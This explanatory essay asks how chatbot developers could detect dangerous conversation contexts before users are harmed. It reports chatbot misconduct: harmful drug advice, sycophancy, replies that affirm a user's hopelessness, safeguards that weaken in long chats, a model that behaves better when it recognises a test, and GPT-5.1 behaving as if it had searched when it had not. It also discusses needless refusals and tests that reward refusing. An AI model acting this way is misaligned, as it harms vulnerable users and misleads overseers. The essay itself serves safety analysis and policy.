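If ChatGPT had ended the conversation after its first, sound reply to the emergency in May, it could not have given the ten hours of advice that followed. But ending it there would also have cut off a frightened friend who might have needed to hear the warning twice. The logs contain no sign that the refusal in 2023 led Sam to a doctor, and he was soon asking again. A rule about illicit drugs might not have covered his last question, since many shops in the United States sell kratom.

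Clinical experts differ on when a chatbot should refuse. Smolin said he would have told Sam he couldn't answer without discussing the dangers, which declines the request but keeps the conversation going. Wang and colleagues, whose team includes eating disorder specialists, warn that indiscriminate refusals can make ordinary concerns about food seem like an illness and deny people useful guidance. The clinicians who advised Pucci and colleagues thought some requests were so risky that any answer that complied would be unsafe. These views are compatible if the chatbot refuses the dangerous part of a request and continues to discuss the rest.

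Tests often fail to reward that kind of reply. Wang and colleagues do distinguish it from a flat refusal, but they leave flat refusals out of the safety score and report them separately. A model that refused the hardest questions and answered only the easy ones could therefore get a misleadingly high score, which readers would notice only if they also checked how often it refused.

People who see hotline messages as often as OpenAI says Adam Raine did may learn to scroll past them, and a user who was only sad or writing fiction may feel dismissed. Routing has also irritated some paying users, who complained in September 2025 that ChatGPT was moving them from GPT-4o to another model in the middle of a conversation. Their complaints don't show how many switches were unnecessary, and some of the users were attached to GPT-4o.

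Needless refusals almost never become public cases. At the rate Anthropic reported, Claude Opus 4.5 would refuse 7,500 of 10 million harmless requests on sensitive subjects. At the invented rates for milder harms, those refusals would produce 0.4 public cases. A developer that learns only from public cases will therefore tend to become too cautious in the contexts that have made the news.

### Should deaths come first anyway?

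There is a good case for giving rare deaths more weight than common, milder harms. A death can't be reversed, while most people recover from a bad diet or a tax penalty. Public cases also come with detailed logs, which developers can use to find exactly where a conversation went wrong, as they can't with a survey. And a company with limited staff has to choose which harms to address first.

In the invented figures, leaving slow, severe harms aside, sudden harms account for 10 of the 12.5 public cases, or 80 per cent. Giving them 80 per cent of the attention would be right if each were 4,000 times as bad as a milder harm, because the 50 sudden harms would then equal 200,000 milder ones, four times the 50,000 in the example. Many people would accept that ratio for a death compared with a week of bad dieting, but it is much harder to accept for a death compared with years of isolation or a lost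 pension. In either case, the ratio comes from how often relatives find logs and reporters choose stories, and no one at the company has judged whether it is right.

The argument is also no reason to neglect the 500 slow, severe harms, some of which would be deaths. A death from an eating disorder or medication error that a chatbot encouraged is just as serious when no family member finds the log. Sam Nelson's mother found his log while looking for his friends' phone numbers. If she had found the numbers somewhere else, his death would have remained an ordinary overdose in the records.

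## Could developers find dangerous contexts before people are harmed?

OpenAI had Sam Nelson's conversations on its systems while he was alive. Developers can see how people use their chatbots long before a newspaper or a court does. They can also think through what might go wrong before they release a model. The usual objection is that nobody can predict what hundreds of millions of people will do with a chatbot, so some lessons have to wait until after release.

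### The argument for learning from release

OpenAI gave its own version of this argument in its longer account of the GPT-4o rollback. It has three premises:

1. People find new uses for a chatbot after its release. OpenAI had seen less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier.
2. Tests cannot cover every conversation. "Our evals won't catch everything," the company wrote.
3. Real use reveals problems that tests miss and shows what matters most to users.

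OpenAI applied the argument only to subtle or emerging problems, not to the severe risks it already knew about.

The first premise fits personal advice better than the other cases. Character.AI offered companionship from the start, and OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023 to respond to people who wanted to hurt themselves. A teenager talking about suicide was not a new kind of user in 2025. When use does change, the developer can see it in its own data, for example as a month-by-month rise in the share of conversations about personal problems.

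The second premise is true of individual conversations, but a developer mainly needs to cover the kinds of conversation that could do serious harm. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, and its safeguards on suicide were weaker in long conversations. Both gaps were broad enough that someone could have listed them in advance. The premise is stronger for a case like Mathias Habib's, because few analysts would have listed a question about Stoicism as a warning sign.

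Whether real use reveals a problem depends on what the developer measures. The first users of the April update rated it well, which initially misled OpenAI. Sam Nelson's conversations about drugs went on for 18 months, and there is no public sign that anyone at OpenAI noticed.

Even if all three premises are true, they only show that developers should keep monitoring conversations after release. A company can do that privately and act on the first bad conversations it finds, so the premises don't justify waiting until newspapers report a death.

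### Measuring use and replaying old conversations

In privacy-preserving measurement, software labels conversations by topic or risk, and researchers see totals instead of individual chats. OpenAI and MIT used this approach to study emotional use of ChatGPT before the April 2025 update. To catch a case like Adam Raine's, the software would have had to count by account as well as by message, because the danger came from one person returning to the subject of suicide for months. Someone would also have needed the authority to act on the results.

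OpenAI can now also estimate how an unreleased model would behave, by having it rewrite the last reply in old conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method for the company on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older tests on difficult prompts were right in 7 of the 13.

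It was less good at predicting the rates themselves. Across all 20 kinds of fault in GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the new model would fail as often as the old one. The table gives three results relevant to the cases here, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Area | Previous model, in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
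| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |

For emotional reliance, the real rate was three times the forecast. The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated system and the live one. Replacing only one reply may also be part of the reason, although simulating more turns brought no meaningful gain in early experiments.

The method would have caught one new fault before launch. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. That is encouraging, but the researchers found the fault in hindsight, and it was fairly common. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

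### Simulated users, clinicians and families

Old conversations contain only the situations that earlier users brought to the chatbot, but researchers can look for others by simulating users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities, such as psychosis, with six kinds of conversational intent, such as romanticising an extreme state of mind, to create 30 simulated users. The researchers used them to test nine chatbots. Testing every combination can reveal a dangerous one that no family has reported.

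Such tests do find faults in products people are using. The Singapore study by Liao and colleagues found sustained harm in most conversations with companion apps. But the team settled on 20 turns per conversation, partly because its simulated conversations had mostly converged by about turn 15. Adam used ChatGPT for seven months, and a test that could have caught his case would have needed hundreds of turns spread over many chats, with the memory feature on and a simulated user who changed over time.

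Nobody yet knows how closely simulated users resemble people in danger. According to its description, the framework's simulated users are not calibrated to real patients. Four clinicians compared only 10 conversations for realism before Mock and colleagues chose the model to simulate teenagers.

The chatbot may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to tell tests from real conversations, it correctly identified at least 98.9 per cent of the conversations in standard tests and mistook 5.4 per cent of real ones for tests. Those tests mostly involved coding, exam questions and attempts to provoke misconduct, so a casual chat with a simulated teenager may be harder to recognise as a test.

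Clinicians can tell a developer which signs matter. In October 2025 OpenAI described a five-step process in which it maps possible harms, measures them, has outside experts check its definitions, changes the model and measures again. The mapping could take place before any incident. But OpenAI's description includes no role for bereaved families.

Families see things that clinicians may miss and chat logs may not show. Sewell Setzer's parents saw him give up basketball and search the house for old devices. Pierre's widow could have told developers in 2023 that the trouble was a chatbot agreeing with him for six weeks. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) shows that many people will report such harm if asked. Its online survey collected 185 accounts of mental harm from users, relatives and friends between August 2025 and February 2026. Many described delusions that the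 chatbot seemed to confirm. The respondents chose to take part, so the survey cannot show how common the harm is, but it gathered far more cases in six months than the courts had.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can also give a new model to a small group first and widen access only if nothing goes wrong. OpenAI already ran A/B tests, and after the rollback it planned an additional "alpha" phase for volunteers. Rarer harms require larger groups. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case, a developer needs about 3/*p* users, where *p* is the chance that any one user is harmed. For a harm that affects 1 user in 100,000, that is about 300,000 people.

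Someone must then recognise the case, and the stage must last long enough for the harm to develop. A two-week trial would probably have caught the April update's flattery if OpenAI had rated the replies instead of users' reactions to them. It would not have caught the slow change in ChatGPT's answers to Sam Nelson. Volunteers are also a poor sample of people at risk, because someone in a crisis is unlikely to sign up for a trial and send feedback.

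### A hazard analysis of long conversations about suicide

Engineers in other industries use hazard analysis to decide what to test. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *E-LENS* (2025), analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, then identify hazards, states where nothing has gone wrong yet but a loss could follow. They map who or what controls the system, ask which control actions could lead to a hazard, and look for the causes. They then write a safety requirement for each cause.

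The example below applies these steps to long conversations about suicide, using facts that companies and families have made public.

In one dangerous context, a teenager or adult disclosed suicidal thoughts to a chatbot early on and now talks to it most nights, often about other things. The conversation is hundreds of messages long and has become affectionate. The loss to prevent is the user's death or injury. The hazard is that the user is still in danger, but the chatbot has stopped responding as if they were.

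The important control action is the chatbot's response to danger, which means taking the danger seriously, refusing anything that would help the user come to harm, and pointing to people who can help. STPA analysts usually consider four ways such an action can go wrong.

| What goes wrong | Example | Would a test with a single message reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The response is missing | The user hints at suicide and the chatbot treats it as philosophy | Only if that message contains the hint |
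| The response is harmful | The chatbot agrees that the user's life is hopeless | Often |
| The response comes too late | The chatbot first mentions help after weeks of warning signs | No |
| The response stops too soon | The chatbot suggests a hotline once, then returns to its earlier tone and breaks its rules | No |

OpenAI described the last of these failures on the day the Raines sued. A developer that worked through the four possibilities would have seen that two of them require a long test, regardless of what it believed about its own model.

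**Existing safeguards, ways they fail, and tests.** The next step is to take each safeguard and ask how it could fail in this situation.

| Safeguard | How it could fail | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Training to respond safely | The early disclosure carries less and less weight as the chat grows | Put a disclosure near the start and a risky request 300 messages later |
| Classifier | No single message reaches the alert level | Use conversations that are alarming only as a whole |
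| Knowledge of earlier danger | The user opens a new chat | Divide the same conversation among ten chats |
| Human review | Reviewers don't handle self-harm, or take too long | Time how long it takes from the first alert until a person reads it |

Before seeing the scores, the developer should decide which test result would stop the launch. Suppose it wants fewer than 1 in 100 of these conversations to contain a forbidden reply. If it runs 300 new conversations and finds no failures, it can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below that limit, because a model with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass only about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A single failure would block the release until the developer fixed the problem and repeated the test with new conversations. Testing against a limit of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations. The results would apply only to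 users like the simulated ones.

A second rule, in a bill analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would stop a chatbot from sending anything more after a user credibly expressed a crisis until a human moderator had reviewed the message. This would have prevented the harmful replies alleged in several of the lawsuits. But it could also leave a frightened person without a reply, so a safer version might end ordinary conversation while still offering crisis contacts and short supportive messages.

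Such an analysis is easy to write after the deaths. Much of the material, such as the Belgian case and the research on sycophancy, was public by 2024. But an analyst in 2024 would also have had many similar tables for scams, eating disorders and harms that never happened. The analysis could not have shown which harm would come first, but it would have required the developer to choose what to test and to record why it left out the rest.

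Most of the evidence that STPA works comes from systems other than chatbots. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) cites Leveson and Thomas, two of the method's pioneers, as saying it can find software-related problems that traditional methods tend to miss. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Google judged in hindsight that finding these defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and software that stops working is easier to recognise as a failure than a sympathetic reply that makes someone worse.

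### How aviation and medicine learn from harm

Other industries try to predict harm, but they also collect reports of it in a standard way, including from people who do not want to go to court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) calls this adverse event reporting and gives several American examples. Reports of aircraft incidents go to the National Transportation Safety Board, reports of vehicle defects to the road safety agency, and reports of illness after vaccination to a system that two health agencies run together. The illness reports can help researchers notice a pattern, although a report does not prove that the vaccine caused the illness.

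Airlines and hospitals also record near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was hurt (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025)). Near misses are more common than accidents, so they can reveal a weakness sooner. American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. Chatbot developers would probably want similar protection, because lawyers for a harmed user's family could otherwise use a company's report as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

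AI most clearly lacks independent investigation. Specialist teams investigate aircraft accidents, and the NTSB publishes detailed records of their findings. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that AI incident databases have no comparable investigators. In the Raine case, each side quotes the parts of the chat history that help it, and the full logs remain under seal. An investigator with access to the logs could describe what happened without having to decide who should pay damages.

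### What a chatbot report could contain

*Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* proposes a public register where clinicians, users and relatives could report harm, as they can for drugs. Developers would have to report too, since only they have the technical records. A useful report from a developer might include:

- the model version, the length of the conversation and the kind of user;
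- what the safeguards detected, and what the company did about it;
- the outcome, if anyone knows it;
- roughly how many similar conversations take place.

Reports, including those of near misses, would go to a public body that could demand logs and publish findings without names. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) relied on volunteers recruited through channels with limited reach, and it recommends that companies share anonymised borderline cases in which no harm followed. By aviation standards, an emergency like the one Sam Nelson survived two weeks before his death would be a near miss worth reporting.

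Developers need reports from people because automated monitors miss some incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Those incidents were faults in the service, and software would probably have more trouble detecting a harmful friendship with a chatbot.

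A count of harms can mislead without a count of similar conversations. If reports of harm double while such conversations quadruple, each conversation has become half as risky. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, almost entirely because a few of the 2025 entries covered large groups of people, including one based on OpenAI's own statement about its users.

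### Which reporting laws apply

Laws that require AI incident reports mostly concern other dangers. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act will adopt the same definition of an incident in 2027. But California's SB 243 covers companion chatbots.

| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What they report | Would it cover a suicide after months of chats? |
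|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including deaths to which the AI led directly or indirectly | Possibly |
| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state's emergency services office | Catastrophic harm, deaths from stolen models or loss of control, dangerous deception by a model | Almost certainly not |
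| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of the most advanced models, to the state | The same incidents as in California | Almost certainly not |
| California SB 243, reports from July 2027 | Companion chatbot operators, to the Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly number of crisis referrals, and protocols | No, except for any referrals beforehand |

The EU rules come closest to requiring developers to report dangers before people are harmed. Under the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a provider has 10 days to report a death if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that its model caused it, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Much would therefore depend on how a company judged its own responsibility. OpenAI, for example, denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. The code also calls for data on near misses, but only when they seem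 connected to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

Mengesha and colleagues note that this duty applies to the model's provider and not to companies that build products on the model, so a companion app that uses another company's model could fall outside it. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" systems, but an ordinary chatbot does not automatically count as one. The EU has also postponed its main high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents.

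SB 243 is the only one of these laws written for conversations about suicide, but the yearly count of crisis referrals it requires (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026) is the wrong measure for finding dangerous contexts. A chatbot that missed every person in danger would have a count of zero. OpenAI says ChatGPT referred Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, which would add more than 100 to the count without showing what was in its other replies. The law also bars personal information about users from the report (Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2025)), which protects privacy but leaves out the individual cases an investigator could learn from.

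By May 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved any chatbot to diagnose or treat a mental disorder, so ChatGPT is not subject to the reporting duties that come with an approved medical device. An advisory committee has been considering how the agency should oversee such tools, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

### Cost, privacy, false alarms and failed predictions

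Running the tests is fairly cheap. The Singapore team's 960 conversations produced 19,200 chatbot replies, a small number for a company with millions of users. Google's pilot suggests that hazard analysis can be inexpensive too. The larger costs come afterwards, when a bad result delays a launch or a company has to pay reviewers to read what its software flags. A small developer may struggle with those costs, but it can use published test conversations.

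Privacy is a harder problem. For their forecasts, Williams and colleagues used only conversations that users had allowed OpenAI to use for improving its models. They removed identifying details and excluded business accounts and Temporary Chats. These limits are sensible, but a teenager at risk may well use a Temporary Chat to hide a conversation, and the method would then miss it.

Outsiders can do some of this work without private data. When the researchers replayed chats from WildChat, a public collection that users had agreed to share, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Incident reports need more detail than public chats provide, and the most useful logs may also be deeply personal. Limiting access to investigators and requiring consent from the user or family would reduce the intrusion but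 not eliminate it.

False alarms do less harm before release than afterwards. If a hazard analysis predicts a danger that never appears, the developer writes an unnecessary test, but a false alarm about a real user can send police to someone's home. OpenAI estimates that more than a million ChatGPT users a week show signs of suicidal planning, so near-miss reporting would fail if it covered every worrying conversation. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the people who check alerts already face a growing burden. A workable rule would cover only conversations in which a safeguard failed, and investigators could examine a random sample of those.

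Some predictions will be wrong even with good methods. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would do slightly better than its predecessor on emotional reliance, but the rate rose. The company found the increase without a lawsuit, a news story or a known death, by measuring real conversations with the same grader one to three weeks after launch. Part of the rise may have come from changes in how people used ChatGPT. Either way, OpenAI learned of it early enough to change the model before most users had spent months talking to it.
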